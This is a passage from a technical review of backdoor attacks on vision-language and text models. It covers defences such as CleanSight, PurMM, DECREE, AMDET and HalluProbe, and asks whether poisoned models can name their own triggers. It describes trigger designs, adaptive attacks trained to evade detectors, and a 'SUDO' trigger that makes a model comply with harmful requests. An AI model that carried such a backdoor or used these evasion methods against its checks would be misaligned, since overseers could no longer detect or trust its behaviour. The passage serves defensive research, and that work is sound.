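$$S^{\ell,h}=\frac{\sum_{j\in\mathcal I_{\text{vis}}}\alpha^{\ell,h}_{q,j}}{\sum_{j\in\mathcal I_{\text{prm}}}\alpha^{\ell,h}_{q,j}}$$

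It does this in three consecutive layers where the model combines image and text (layers 10 to 12 in LLaVA-1.5). The ratios form a vector $s$ with one entry for each head in each layer. Keeping the heads separate worked better than averaging them, because an average can hide an extreme value in one head.

The defender runs 200 clean examples through the model and records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of every entry. The distance of a new input from normal is

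$$d(s)=\left\lVert\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma}\right\rVert_2$$

where the division applies to each entry separately. The threshold $\gamma$ is the 99th percentile of the distances among the clean examples, and CleanSight flags an input if $d(s)>\gamma$.

Take a model with one relevant layer and two heads, and suppose that $\gamma=3$. The table follows a suspect input through the calculation.

| | Attention on image | Attention on prompt | Ratio | Clean mean | Clean standard deviation | Deviation |
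|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 5 |
| Head 2 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 1 |

The distance is $\sqrt{5^2+1^2}\approx5.1$, so CleanSight flags the input. An input with ratios of 0.50 and 0.45 would deviate by 1 and −1, so its distance would be about 1.4 and CleanSight would not flag it.

For a flagged input, CleanSight looks at the last of these layers, $\ell_e$, and selects every image token that receives more than a small amount $\tau$ of attention from any head:

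$$M=\Big\{j\in\mathcal I_{\text{vis}}:\ \max_h\alpha^{\ell_e,h}_{q,j}>\tau\Big\}$$

Suppose the example image has four tokens. Head 1 gives them 0.30, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and head 2 gives them 0.04, 0.20, 0.03 and 0.03. With $\tau=0.10$, CleanSight selects the first token because of head 1 and the second because of head 2. In all later layers, and for every word of the answer, it adds a large negative number to these tokens' attention scores before the model converts the scores into shares. The two tokens then receive almost no attention. If they would otherwise have received half the attention in a later layer, every other token's share doubles there.

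The default $\tau$ of 0.0001 is so low that a head spreading 6% of its attention evenly over LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens puts all of them above the threshold. CleanSight may therefore remove most of the image, not just the trigger. In a separate test, a threshold of 0.001 was enough to reduce the ASR to almost zero.

Pruning every input this heavily, flagged or not, lowered accuracy on clean questions by only 9 to 14 points. The researchers suggest that accuracy did not fall further because the early layers have already passed the image's content on to other tokens by the time pruning starts. When they read out the model's most likely next word layer by layer, the first word of the target overtook the correct answer only in layers 24 to 32, much later than the pruning. CleanSight also has to remove the right tokens, since deleting a random 90% of tokens left the ASR at 99% to 100%.

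### Results on questions and captions

The main experiments used LLaVA-1.5, fine-tuned on 3,000 examples, and covered six attacks, two question datasets and two caption datasets. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR, %) on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, and on COCO captions. Without a defence, the ASR was at least 98% in every row. ZIP, an older defence, blurs the image and removes its colour, then restores the lost detail with an image generator. TrojVLM and VLOOD are attacks that use image patches to make the model insert a phrase into an otherwise normal answer.

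| Trigger or attack | Questions: transformed image | Questions: ZIP | Questions: CleanSight | Captions: transformed image | Captions: ZIP | Captions: CleanSight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 82.8 | 80.5 | 0.0 | 31.3 | 34.3 | 0.0 |
| Faint overlaid picture | 97.7 | 84.8 | 0.0 | 87.5 | 65.2 | 0.0 |
| Pattern that varies with the image | 100.0 | 74.2 | 0.0 | 43.8 | 54.7 | 0.0 |
| Slight warping | 92.6 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 59.4 | 5.9 | 0.4 |
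| TrojVLM | 89.8 | 85.9 | 3.1 | 94.1 | 89.8 | 0.0 |
| VLOOD | 93.4 | 95.3 | 0.0 | 96.9 | 89.5 | 0.4 |

Plain blurring left attack success at 98% or higher on both sets of questions. The claim that changing pixels hardly helps is therefore fair for question answering but too strong for captioning, where transformations cut a patch trigger's success by two thirds. ZIP almost stopped the warping attack on both tasks.

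With CleanSight, the attack success rate (ASR) was at most 4.7% in all 24 settings. Most of the published rates are multiples of 1/256, so each test probably used 256 triggered inputs. That is too few to rule out a true rate of about 1%.

Clean performance usually changed by a few points at most. Exceptions included models attacked with VLOOD, whose accuracy on a second set of questions fell from 66.5% to 53.3% and whose CIDEr caption score on Flickr8k fell from 104 to 86. The method also worked on models with different designs. On four sizes of Qwen3-VL, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, it reduced the success rate of three attacks from 100% to zero, and accuracy fell by at most 2.6 points.

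The threshold should flag about 1% of clean inputs, but the measured rate was 2% to 5% for three standard attacks, perhaps because the averages and the threshold come from the same 200 examples. At a rate of 4%, if one input in 10,000 contained a trigger, CleanSight would flag about 400 clean inputs for each triggered one. A service that refused every flagged input would turn away many legitimate users. Pruning flagged inputs would do much less harm. If accuracy on flagged questions fell by 11 points, the average over all questions would fall by less than half a point.

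Detection also worked at lower poisoning rates. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* reports that with 1% of the 3,000 examples poisoned, CleanSight caught at least 97% of triggered inputs and left an ASR of at most 2.7%. The same experiment shows that image triggers do not always need much poisoned data. Without the defence, those 30 examples were enough for a patch to succeed every time, whereas 200 had almost no effect in *BackdoorVLM*, possibly because *BackdoorVLM* varied the patch's position and the CleanSight experiment kept it in the upper-left corner.

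### Removing tokens from every image

CleanSight first decides whether an input is suspicious. Jiang, Liang and colleagues, in *PurMM* (2026), leave out this decision and remove the most conspicuous tokens from every image. For image token $j$ in a sequence of $T$ tokens, PurMM calculates the average attention from itself and the tokens after it:

$$v_j=\frac{1}{T-j+1}\sum_{i=j}^{T}\bar A_{ij}$$

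where $\bar A_{ij}$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$, averaged over the heads. In each layer, a clustering algorithm groups the image tokens by $v_j$, and PurMM marks the group with the highest average.

This marks too many tokens, so PurMM narrows them down. In shallow layers, attention looked much the same for clean and triggered images, while in deeper layers it concentrated on the trigger. PurMM therefore arranges the tokens in a grid matching the image and keeps a mark only if it lies within one square of a token marked in the deeper half of the model. It then sets the embeddings of the tokens that are still marked to zero and generates the answer again.

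Jiang and colleagues report that this sharply reduced attack success on LLaVA and InternVL2.5, kept performance on clean inputs close to normal and often recovered the correct answer. They designed the defence for small local triggers. Their experiments used a black square in the centre of the image, with sides one sixteenth as long as the image's, which touches about four of LLaVA's 576 tokens.

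PurMM's clustering always produces a group with the highest attention, even in a clean image. If four tokens had average attention of 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.45, PurMM would mark the last one. If the averages were 0.02, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.06, it would probably mark two harmless tokens. PurMM also removes marked tokens before the language model's first layer, so the model cannot use their content, whereas with CleanSight it can.

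### Learning where to mask

Semantic Reward Defense (SRD) (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) hides parts of the image instead of its tokens. It uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good choices, to train a program to place red squares on pictures. The program chooses a position and a width of 20 to 80 pixels. Its reward depends on whether the caption becomes more fluent and closer in meaning to a clean model's caption.

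SRD masks every picture in the suspect fine-tuning set, and the defender then trains the backdoored model again on the masked pictures. Like the other attention-based defences, it relies on the observation that the trigger attracts the model's attention, but it needs the training data and another training run, and it does not check inputs during use.

On the captioning model OpenFlamingo, with 10% of the data poisoned, SRD reduced the ASR to 3.6% for TrojVLM and 5.6% for Shadowcast. The paper highlights these figures, but they are its best results on COCO. The table compares them with results for other attacks and for randomly placed masks (ASR, %).

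| Attack on COCO captions | No defence | Random masks | SRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.9 | 73.5 | 45.7 |
| Faint overlaid picture | 99.5 | 70.9 | 57.4 |
| VLOOD | 99.8 | 77.6 | 38.5 |
| TrojVLM | 99.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Shadowcast | 96.4 | 10.8 | 5.6 |

Random masks did almost as well as SRD against TrojVLM, so most of SRD's effect on that attack comes from masking and retraining, not from learning where to put the masks. Learned positions helped more against patches and VLOOD but left both attacks usable. On clean pictures, Xu and colleagues measured an average CIDEr of 91.8, compared with 103.9 for a model trained on clean data. The largest loss was 14.7%.

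### Scrambling the question

If a trigger in the image controls the answer, the question should no longer matter. Rong, Huang and colleagues, in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model* (2026), test this directly. Their detector, Trap on Text, replaces every token of the question with a random one and asks the model again about the same image. An input is suspicious if the two answers, $a$ and $\tilde a$, share a phrase of some minimum length. The detector then compares how uncertain the model was in each case:

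$$\mathrm{CDG}=|H(a)-H(\tilde a)|$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the model's word choices, averaged over the answer. A clean model might go from 0.2 to 1.9 when the question is turned into nonsense, a gap of 1.7. A triggered model might go from 0.10 to 0.15, and Trap on Text flags the input because the gap is only 0.05.

On two question sets and two models, the detector reduced the ASR of patch and overlaid-picture triggers from at least 91% to at most 0.3%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. When the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the data, up to 4.8% of attacks still succeeded. The method may work less well for captioning, which was not tested, because a clean model could describe the picture even if the instruction made no sense.

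The table compares what the four methods that check individual inputs require.

| Method | What it does with an input | Access to the model | Clean reference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDetCLIP | Flags it | Image and text embeddings | A small set of images |
| Trap on Text | Flags it | Answers and word probabilities | None |
| CleanSight | Flags it, then prunes image tokens | Attention, which the defender must also be able to change | 200 examples by default |
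| PurMM | Removes image tokens and answers again | Attention and image-token embeddings | None |

CleanSight and PurMM rely on the model's attention values, which customers can rarely see if they only use the model through an online service, so these methods are mainly tools for the provider. Trap on Text and PurMM generate two answers for each input, which roughly doubles the computation.

### Triggers and images that strain the assumptions

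A trigger spread over the whole image has no small region to remove. CleanSight still kept the ASR at or below 2.7% on all four datasets when the trigger was an overlaid picture, because the image as a whole drew attention away from the question. It needed a slightly lower pruning threshold than for a patch, since each token received less of the excess attention. PurMM's filter is poorly suited to this case because it is designed for a compact group of tokens, and removing only the most conspicuous ones could leave much of the trigger in place.

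Text triggers are harder for all of these methods. A trigger word might reduce attention on the image, and CleanSight could detect this because its distance counts deviations in both directions. But it would then prune image tokens and leave the word in place, so the flag would help only a service that refuses flagged inputs. Trap on Text would scramble the trigger word along with the rest of the question, so the second answer would differ from the first and the input would look clean. *TCAP* reports a disturbed balance of attention whatever form the trigger takes, but it filters fine-tuning data, where the defender can compare many examples.

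When the trigger is a natural object, such as a traffic light, neutralising it can remove the evidence the model needs. If the model can no longer detect the light, it won't give the attacker's answer when asked whether the car may drive on, but it may still give a wrong one. This would count as a success under ASR. BDetCLIP may fail to detect such a trigger. Niu and colleagues attribute its success to most triggers being meaningless patterns that match no description well. A traffic light matches descriptions of traffic lights, so changing the wording may affect the image's match with the text much as it does for a clean image. The main tests of CleanSight, PurMM and BDetCLIP used artificial patterns, so they provide little evidence about natural objects.

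CleanSight can also mistake a clean image for a triggered one. If someone asks for the number on a distant road sign, the model should concentrate on the sign, which raises the ratio that CleanSight measures. In a false alarm, CleanSight would prune the tokens that show the number. The model may have read the number by then, but the loss on questions about one small detail could still be much larger than the average of 9 to 14 points. PurMM would probably do more damage, because it deletes the tokens before the language model processes them. Including such questions among CleanSight's 200 reference examples would raise the threshold and reduce false alarms, but CleanSight might then miss weaker triggers.

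### Attackers who know the check

CleanSight has been tested against adaptive attacks more than the other methods. The attacker trained the backdoor to keep the attention ratio near its clean level in the first experiment, to keep the distance $d$ within the clean range in the second, and to spread attention evenly over the image in the third. CleanSight reduced the success rate of patch and overlay attacks to zero in all three. Attacks using a pattern that varies with the image were the most successful, at 7.4% in the first experiment and 4.2% in the second.

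The researchers argue that a backdoor has to redirect attention to work, so hiding the redirection would destroy the backdoor. The results are consistent with this but don't establish it, because the attackers mostly failed to hide the signal. CleanSight still detected at least 92% of the triggered inputs. The paper gives only one result for each combination of strategy and trigger, and an attacker who tried several penalty strengths, as in the tests of OrthoPurify, might do better. Spreading attention evenly may also have been a poor way to avoid pruning, since at the default $\tau$ even an average token can exceed the threshold.

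Rong and colleagues tested two attacks designed to evade Trap on Text. Varying the wording of the target left an ASR of 3.8% for a patch and 4.5% for an overlaid picture. Combining the image trigger with an unrelated word in the question left 4.5% and 0.7%, but these attacks had succeeded only 32% and 22% of the time without a defence. The second result is surprising, because scrambling the question removes the word and should stop the target from appearing again. The image trigger probably worked without the word in many cases, so an attack that needed both would be a harder test. Niu and colleagues leave adaptive attacks on BDetCLIP to future work, which is a significant gap because the method depends on a single direction in the embedding space.

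## Knowing that a model is backdoored when the trigger is unknown

CleanSight and the other runtime checks examine one input at a time. Someone deciding whether to adopt a downloaded model has to assess the model itself, perhaps without ever seeing a triggered input. Awareness means knowing that a particular model is backdoored, and it comes in degrees.

### Four levels of awareness

A defender may suspect that a model is compromised for reasons such as an unknown publisher. Confirming that it contains a backdoor requires evidence strong enough to act on. The defender may go further and identify the target, or recover the trigger or a pattern that works like it.

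A company that downloads a captioning model from an account with no history has grounds for suspicion. If a scanner with a low error rate flags the model, the company is close to confirming that it is backdoored. If the scan also shows that the model is unusually likely to write "dog", the company can watch for that word in its captions. But to check whether a repair has worked, it needs a pattern that turns captions into "dog". These levels of awareness need not come in order, since some scanners point to a target without finding any trigger. Asking the model itself might also reveal a backdoor, but the scanners described here don't rely on that.

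Anyone who uses other people's models has some reason to suspect a backdoor. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. They found that the conditions for backdoor attacks occur in practice, although researchers often assume that attackers can alter an unrealistically large share of the training data. That criticism doesn't apply when someone downloads a finished model, because whoever trained it controlled all the data. The survey also asked respondents how likely they thought they were to notice an attack. Confidence about noticing a backdoor means little unless they scan their models, since ordinary testing doesn't reveal one.

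### Why ordinary tests reveal nothing

*Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) compared the embeddings of 1,024 random images in a clean image encoder and a backdoored one. The average similarity between images was 0.22 in the clean encoder and 0.24 in the backdoored one. With the trigger on every image, it was 0.29 in the clean encoder and 0.99 in the backdoored one. The second comparison clearly reveals the backdoor, but only someone who already has the trigger can make it.

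Guessing the trigger is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 125 trillion possible triggers of just three tokens.

Testing an application built on the encoder can also mislead. Feng and colleagues trained three classifiers on one backdoored encoder, whose target was a picture of the digit one. They scanned each classifier with Neural Cleanse, an older method that searches for a small trigger for every category and treats an anomaly index above 2 as suspicious. The index was 2.18 for the digit classifier, but 1.49 for road signs and 1.23 for everyday objects, neither of which had a category for the target. A defender who tested only those two classifiers would have wrongly cleared the encoder.

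### DECREE: an abnormally small pattern

Feng and colleagues' scanner, DECREE, examines the encoder directly. It searches for the smallest pattern that, like the trigger, makes the encoder produce similar embeddings for different images. InverTune also uses this technique, called trigger inversion, but DECREE doesn't require guessing the target first.

Let $t$ be a pattern and $m_{ij}$ the share of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ that the pattern replaces. For colour $c$, the altered image is

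$$x'_{ijc}=(1-m_{ij})\,x_{ijc}+m_{ij}\,t_{ijc}$$

The paper prints the mask $m$ the other way round, but the method only makes sense if a small mask means a small trigger. With $e(x)$ as the embedding of image $x$, DECREE solves

$$\min_{m,t}\ \lVert m\rVert_1\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\frac1{N^2}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N}\cos\big(e(x'_p),e(x'_q)\big)>0.99$$

for batches of $N$ images that all receive the same pattern. It then divides the size of the mask by the largest size an image can have, and flags the encoder if the ratio is below 0.1.

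In one experiment the images were 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the largest possible mask size was $32\times32\times3=3{,}072$. The trigger was a white square of 10 by 10 pixels, which has a size of 300 on this scale. The masks DECREE recovered had an average size of 113.99, little more than a third of the trigger's size. The ratio to the largest possible size was $113.99/3{,}072\approx0.037$, and DECREE flagged the encoders. The encoders evidently respond to part of the trigger, so the pattern DECREE recovers works like the trigger but need not look like it. DECREE also doesn't identify the target.

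Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders. It flagged 330 of the 333 backdoored ones and wrongly flagged two of the 111 clean ones. All three backdoored encoders it missed were CLIP encoders with captions as their targets. These results apply to strong backdoors with small triggers. When the target was an image, they included only encoders with an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 99%. DECREE missed a separate attack whose trigger covered the whole image; the ratio was about 0.23.

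An attacker who knows the method can add a training penalty that makes triggered images look less alike. The table gives averages over ten encoders for each penalty strength.

| Strength of penalty | ASR (%) | DECREE's ratio | Below 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.7 | 0.056 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 93.6 | 0.084 | Yes |
| 1 | 69.9 | 0.140 | No |
| 2 | 31.0 | 0.276 | No |

Feng and colleagues conclude that an attacker can hardly evade DECREE while keeping a high success rate. But a backdoor that works 70% of the time is still dangerous, and many attackers would accept that lower rate to pass the scan.

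### TIJO: searching the image and the question together

An image scanner finds little if the backdoor needs a visual pattern and a word together. *TIJO* (Sur, Sikka and colleagues, 2023) addresses such backdoors in models that answer questions about pictures. These models first run an object detector, which describes 36 regions of the image, and then choose from a fixed list of answers.

TIJO tries every answer $y$ as a possible target. For each one, it searches for words $t$ to add to the question and a vector $u$ to add to the detector's features $D(x)$:

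$$\min_{t,u}\ \mathbb E_{(x,q)}\Big[\mathcal L\big(y,\ f(q\oplus t,\ D(x)+u)\big)\Big]$$

Here $q$ is the question, and the loss $\mathcal L$ is low when the model $f$ gives the answer $y$. Sur and colleagues first tried to optimise a visible patch, but the detector might not select the region containing it, or might discard details the search needed. Working with the detector's output avoids both problems. A word can't change gradually, so at each step TIJO uses the gradient to estimate which word in the vocabulary would lower the loss most, and swaps it in.

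After trying all the answers, TIJO keeps the one with the lowest loss as the suspected target, together with its words and features. A small classifier, trained on models known to be clean or backdoored, then uses the loss to predict whether the model is backdoored. The table shows the AUC (%) for telling backdoored models from clean ones.

| Planted trigger | Search words only | Search image features only | Search both |
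|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 98 | 52 | 98 |
| Plain patch | 39 | 100 | 99 |
| Optimised patch | 40 | 99 | 95 |
| Word and patch, both required | 46 | 67 | 92 |

Searching both the image and the text is essential when the trigger spans them, and has little downside when it is in only one. The share of answers that the recovered trigger changed was almost useless for detecting backdoors with the joint search, with an AUC of 53%, because the search could also find combinations of words and features that changed the answers of clean models. Some clean models had a loss near zero, as if they were backdoored. Sur and colleagues call these cases "natural trojans".

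TIJO's sweep can't be applied directly to current generative models, which write free text and have no fixed list of answers to try. Later scanners for these models look for other signs of a backdoor.

### Assimilation Matters: when every token looks the same

DECREE doesn't handle triggers in text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, propose a scanner called AMDET for the text encoders of contrastive models. It relies on a side effect that they call feature assimilation. An encoder represents each token of a caption separately, and in an ordinary caption these representations differ. When the caption contains a trigger, the other tokens give most of their attention to it, and all the representations become similar. For a text of $N$ tokens with representations $x_1,\dots,x_N$, the measure is

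$$\mathrm{Sim}=\frac1{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\cos(x_i,x_j)$$

If three tokens have a similarity of 0.7 between each pair, the average is $(3+6\times0.7)/9=0.8$, because it includes each token's similarity of 1 to itself. Captions with a trigger typically scored around 0.8.

AMDET doesn't search for the trigger's words. It inserts an artificial embedding $v$ at the start of thousands of ordinary texts and adjusts it to do three things: make the tokens alike, move the output away from the original one, and make the suspect encoder disagree with a trusted version of the same model. It flags the encoder if it finds a $v$ that meets these conditions:

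- For at least 99% of test texts, the similarity measure exceeds 0.8.
- For at least 95%, the new output has a negative similarity to the original output.
- The loss around $v$ is shaped mostly like a bowl.

The tests covered 1,800 backdoored encoders and 1,800 clean ones fine-tuned on harmless captions. The encoders came from CLIP, LongCLIP (a version of CLIP for longer texts) and SigLIP (a related model with a different training loss). The false-positive rates in the table can be calculated from the other columns if each row had equal numbers of clean and backdoored encoders, as the whole collection did.

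| Encoder | Target | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | Implied false-positive rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Text | 91.7 | 87.3 | 13 |
| CLIP | Image | 90.7 | 87.7 | 13 |
| LongCLIP | Text | 98.0 | 88.3 | 13 |
| LongCLIP | Image | 94.7 | 87.9 | 13 |
| SigLIP | Text | 79.7 | 100 | 0 |
| SigLIP | Image | 78.7 | 100 | 0 |

A false-positive rate of 13% would make most flags wrong if backdoored models are rare. The rate for CLIP could be even higher, because further experiments at the same thresholds gave a precision of only 75.7%.

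AMDET also gives the defender some idea of the target. On CLIP and LongCLIP, the similarity between the output it obtained with $v$ and the output of the real trigger was 0.83 to 0.88. Wang and colleagues passed this output to an image generator, which produced pictures resembling the target. On SigLIP, the similarity was only about 0.5.

AMDET detected no backdoors without the trusted version for comparison, so it has the same limitation as PSR and OrthoPurify. Against attackers who trained their backdoors to avoid assimilation, recall stayed at 96% or higher and the ASR at 97.5% or higher. Those attackers lost little attack success, so a stronger penalty would have been a more informative test.

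### Scanning the models people use now

Scanning an encoder is no use if the attacker never touched it. When developers adapt CLIP by prompt tuning, they leave both encoders alone and train a small network that adjusts the text prompt to suit each image. Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *CLIP-Inspector*, scan for backdoors in this added network. For each of 50 categories, their scanner searches for a faint pattern that moves unrelated photographs into that category. It then scores category $c$ by how often the pattern works and how low the search's loss falls:

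$$S(c)=z_{\text{ASR}}(c)-z_{\text{loss}}(c)$$

Each $z$ is the number of standard deviations from the average over all categories. CLIP-Inspector standardises the scores again and flags the model if the highest is at least 2. The highest-scoring category is the suspected target, and its pattern is the recovered trigger.

CLIP-Inspector judged 47 of 50 models correctly. The collection covered ten datasets and four attacks, so it probably held 40 backdoored models and ten clean ones, and flagging every model would have been right 80% of the time. The AUC of 97.3% is better evidence that the scores separate the two groups. The default threshold of 2 looks too low. If a clean model's 50 scores followed a bell curve, the highest would exceed 2 about two-thirds of the time. Jindal and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on models with known status where possible. They also repaired models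 by fine-tuning them on correctly labelled images that carried the recovered pattern. This reduced the ASR to below 10% and changed accuracy by at most about one point.

For generative models, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluProbe*, look for the target in the model's mistakes. They reason that poisoned training makes a model more inclined to write the target word even without the trigger, although a clear picture normally hides this. HalluProbe adds heavy noise to a clean image $V$ to produce $V'$, and replaces the model's score $\ell(y)$ for each possible next word $y$ with

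$$\ell'(y)=(1+\lambda)\,\ell(y\mid V')-\lambda\,\ell(y\mid V)$$

Suppose $\lambda=1$ and "skier" scores 7 on the clear picture and 4 on the noisy one, while "dog" scores 1 and 3. The new scores are 1 for "skier" and 5 for "dog". In one of the paper's examples, a backdoored model shown a skier in mid-air described a dog skiing.

HalluProbe also generates a second description with a method that suppresses such mistakes, and keeps only the words that appear in the first description but not the second. It collects these words over 100 images and subtracts the share of the second most common word from that of the most common. If "dog" made up 6% of the words and the second most common word 2.5%, the gap would be 0.035, above the threshold of 0.023.

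Across three models and six attacks, HalluProbe detected 79% to 100% of the backdoored models in each setting and wrongly flagged one or two of the 24 clean ones. Guo and colleagues tested attacks that replace one word with another. A backdoor that instead makes the model comply with harmful requests might leave no recurring word to find. A model fine-tuned on clean pictures of dogs might also hallucinate dogs and be wrongly flagged.

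EntropyScan gives a verdict and nothing more. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EntropyScan*, measure how the first layer of the language model spreads its attention over the image. If $p_j$ is token $j$'s share of the attention on the image, the measure is

$$H=1-\sum_jp_j^2$$

Four equal shares give 0.75, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.48. EntropyScan compares the suspect model with the official version on 200 clean images and flags it if the AUC between their deviation scores is at least 80%. It raised no false alarms on 96 clean fine-tuned models and had an average recall of 97.3% on 96 backdoored ones.

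The weaker backdoors were harder to find. With 0.28% of the data poisoned, one attack succeeded 21.9% of the time, but the average AUC was 77.3%, below the threshold. An attacker who trained the model's attention to look normal reduced the AUC to 81.3% and still succeeded 70.3% of the time. Ge and colleagues present this as evidence of robustness, but that AUC is so close to the threshold that a slightly stronger penalty on abnormal attention might have let the attacker evade the scan.

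All six scanners give a verdict and need access to the model's internals. They differ in what else they tell the defender.

| Scanner | Models | Target identified | Trigger recovered | What else the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | Image encoders | No | A pattern that acts like it | Up to 1,000 images |
| TIJO | Question answering with a fixed list of answers | Yes | Words and image features | Clean examples, and models of known status |
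| AMDET | Text encoders | Approximately | An embedding, not words | 4,000 texts and a trusted version of the model |
| CLIP-Inspector | Prompt-tuned CLIP | Yes | A faint pattern | 1,000 unrelated images and a list of categories |
| HalluProbe | Generative models | A likely word | No | 100 images, and models of known status to set the threshold |
| EntropyScan | Generative models | No | No | 200 images and the official version of the model |

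The timing of the scan also matters. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) showed that some backdoors stay dormant until someone fine-tunes the model on clean data.

### When nobody planted the trigger

AMDET's search also found an embedding in OpenAI's official CLIP, which nobody is known to have attacked, that made the text encoder ignore the rest of the prompt. When Wang and colleagues used this embedding with an image generator, quite different prompts produced nearly identical pictures. They call this a natural backdoor feature and compare it to universal adversarial perturbations, patterns that mislead an ordinary model on almost any input.

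AMDET's bowl-shape condition is meant to exclude such cases. The scanner varies $v$ in two directions and calculates how the loss curves at many nearby points. Each point gives two curvature values, which are both positive where the surface curves upwards in every direction. AMDET requires at least 80% of the values to be positive. This assumes that backdoor training leaves a smooth minimum around the trigger, while the loss around an accidental feature is irregular. A smooth minimum isn't conclusive evidence of a backdoor, since the search minimises the loss in clean models too and could reach one there. In a test on CLIP, raising the requirement to 90% increased precision only from 75.7% to 78.4% and cut recall from 97.3% to 90.1%.

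Whether an unplanted trigger counts as a backdoor depends on the definition. NIST's definition requires someone to have tampered with the training data, which would exclude triggers learned by accident. A definition based on behaviour rightly includes the pattern that models learned from CC3M's birthday-cake pictures, because anyone who discovers it can exploit it just as if an attacker had planted it.

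The embedding in OpenAI's CLIP is a weaker candidate for a backdoor. It need not correspond to any word, so a user may be unable to type it. There is also no evidence that particular training examples caused the model to respond to it. If every such weakness counted as a backdoor, probably every large model would have one, and a defender would learn nothing from a scanner's result.

A workable definition of a backdoor would require a trigger that can occur in a real input and a response that the model learned from particular training examples, whether or not anyone intended it. The cake pattern meets this definition, but the CLIP embedding doesn't unless someone finds words that have the same effect. Confirming a backdoor is enough reason to reject or repair a model, but it doesn't establish that the publisher did anything wrong. Comparing the model with a trusted earlier version can show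 that the response appeared during fine-tuning. An investigator would need the fine-tuning data, or a record of where it came from, to find out whether someone put the response there on purpose.

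## Whether a model can report its own backdoor

DECREE, HalluProbe and the other scanners examine a model from the outside. A defender could also ask a generative model whether it has a backdoor and what the trigger is. This is not possible with CLIP and other contrastive models, which do not write text. All the direct evidence on whether a model can report its own backdoor comes from text-only models. No published study appears to have tested whether a backdoored vision-language model can name its own trigger.

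### What counts as self-awareness

*From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines backdoor self-awareness as the ability to name the trigger when it is absent from the prompt. Suppose an attacker has trained a text model to comply with any harmful request that contains the word "SUDO". The model meets the definition only if it can produce "SUDO" unaided. It does not qualify by merely saying yes when asked whether it has a backdoor, by flagging "SUDO" as suspicious when the word appears in a prompt, or by admitting that it sometimes gives harmful advice, which describes the backdoor's target but not its trigger.

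To score this ability, Shen and colleagues ask the model for $k$ guesses $s'_1,\dots,s'_k$ and compare the best one with the real trigger $s$:

$$\text{Awareness@}k=\mathbb E_c\left[\max_{1\le i\le k}\frac{|s'_i\cap s|}{|s'_i\cup s|}\right]$$

The fraction is the number of pieces of text, such as words, that the guess and the trigger share, divided by the number that occur in either. The average is over prompts $c$ that don't contain the trigger. If the trigger is "SUDO" and the best guess is "SUDO mode", the prompt scores 0.5.

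### What poisoned models say without special training

Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) found in *Tell Me About Yourself* that fine-tuned text models could sometimes identify that they had a backdoor but could not state the trigger by default. The usual explanation is the reversal curse, the tendency of language models that learn "A is B" to fail when asked about B. Poisoned training teaches a model to go from the trigger to the misbehaviour, but naming the trigger requires going from the misbehaviour to the trigger.

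Reversed training data is meant to fix this. The defender adds a second copy of every training example with the question and answer swapped, so that the model also learns to write a prompt that would lead to a given response. According to Shen and colleagues, earlier work found that reversed data helped large models such as GPT-4o. But that test was easier, because the model was given a bad response and only the prompt it wrote was checked for the trigger.

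Shen and colleagues tested smaller models with their own stricter test and found almost no ability to report a backdoor. They poisoned one model with 8 billion parameters and another with 7 billion. After ordinary poisoning, both models scored zero no matter how many guesses they made. After training on reversed data, the models scored 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses per prompt.

### Rewarding guesses that work

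Shen and colleagues then added reinforcement learning. They give the model a request without the trigger, explain what a backdoor is, and ask for one candidate trigger. They add the candidate $s'$ to ten requests and run the model that had learned from reversed data on them. Another language model judges whether each response shows the target behaviour, and the share that does is the effectiveness reward $R_{\text{ASR}}$. Because real triggers tend to be short, a second reward depends on the candidate's length of $n$ tokens:

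$$R_{\text{len}}(s')=\begin{cases}1-0.025\,(n-1) & 1\le n\le 20\\ 0.5\,e^{-0.5(n-20)} & n>20\end{cases}$$

The total is

$$R(s')=\tfrac12\,R_{\text{ASR}}(s')\,\big(1+R_{\text{len}}(s')\big)$$

A two-token candidate that works on nine of the ten requests scores $0.5\times0.9\times1.975\approx0.89$. A candidate that never works scores zero, however short it is.

In training, the model generates eight guesses at a time, and the better ones become more likely in future. At first nearly every guess gets zero reward, which leaves little to learn from, so Shen and colleagues store the best guesses and mix them in with later ones. In a run without this store, the model produced the correct trigger 13 times but never learned to produce it consistently, and the reward levelled off at about 0.3.

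With the store, the reward rose suddenly for four of the five backdoors tested. For "SUDO", it reached about 0.8 within about 20 training steps. With five guesses per prompt, the final awareness scores ranged from about 0.54 to 1, compared with at most 0.008 before reinforcement learning. The lowest score was for a trigger made of ten copies of one character. The model named five copies, which were enough to activate the backdoor.

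It is doubtful how much of this is self-knowledge. The reward comes from testing candidate triggers, so the procedure is a form of trigger inversion in which the model proposes the candidates. Once a guess works, training makes the model repeat it. The final evaluation uses new requests but the same trigger, so a memorised answer would score just as well. The best evidence that the model contributes something is that reinforcement learning failed when Shen and colleagues left out the reversed examples. Those examples had presumably taught the model to write prompts containing the trigger, so it guessed the trigger often enough for the reward to reinforce it.

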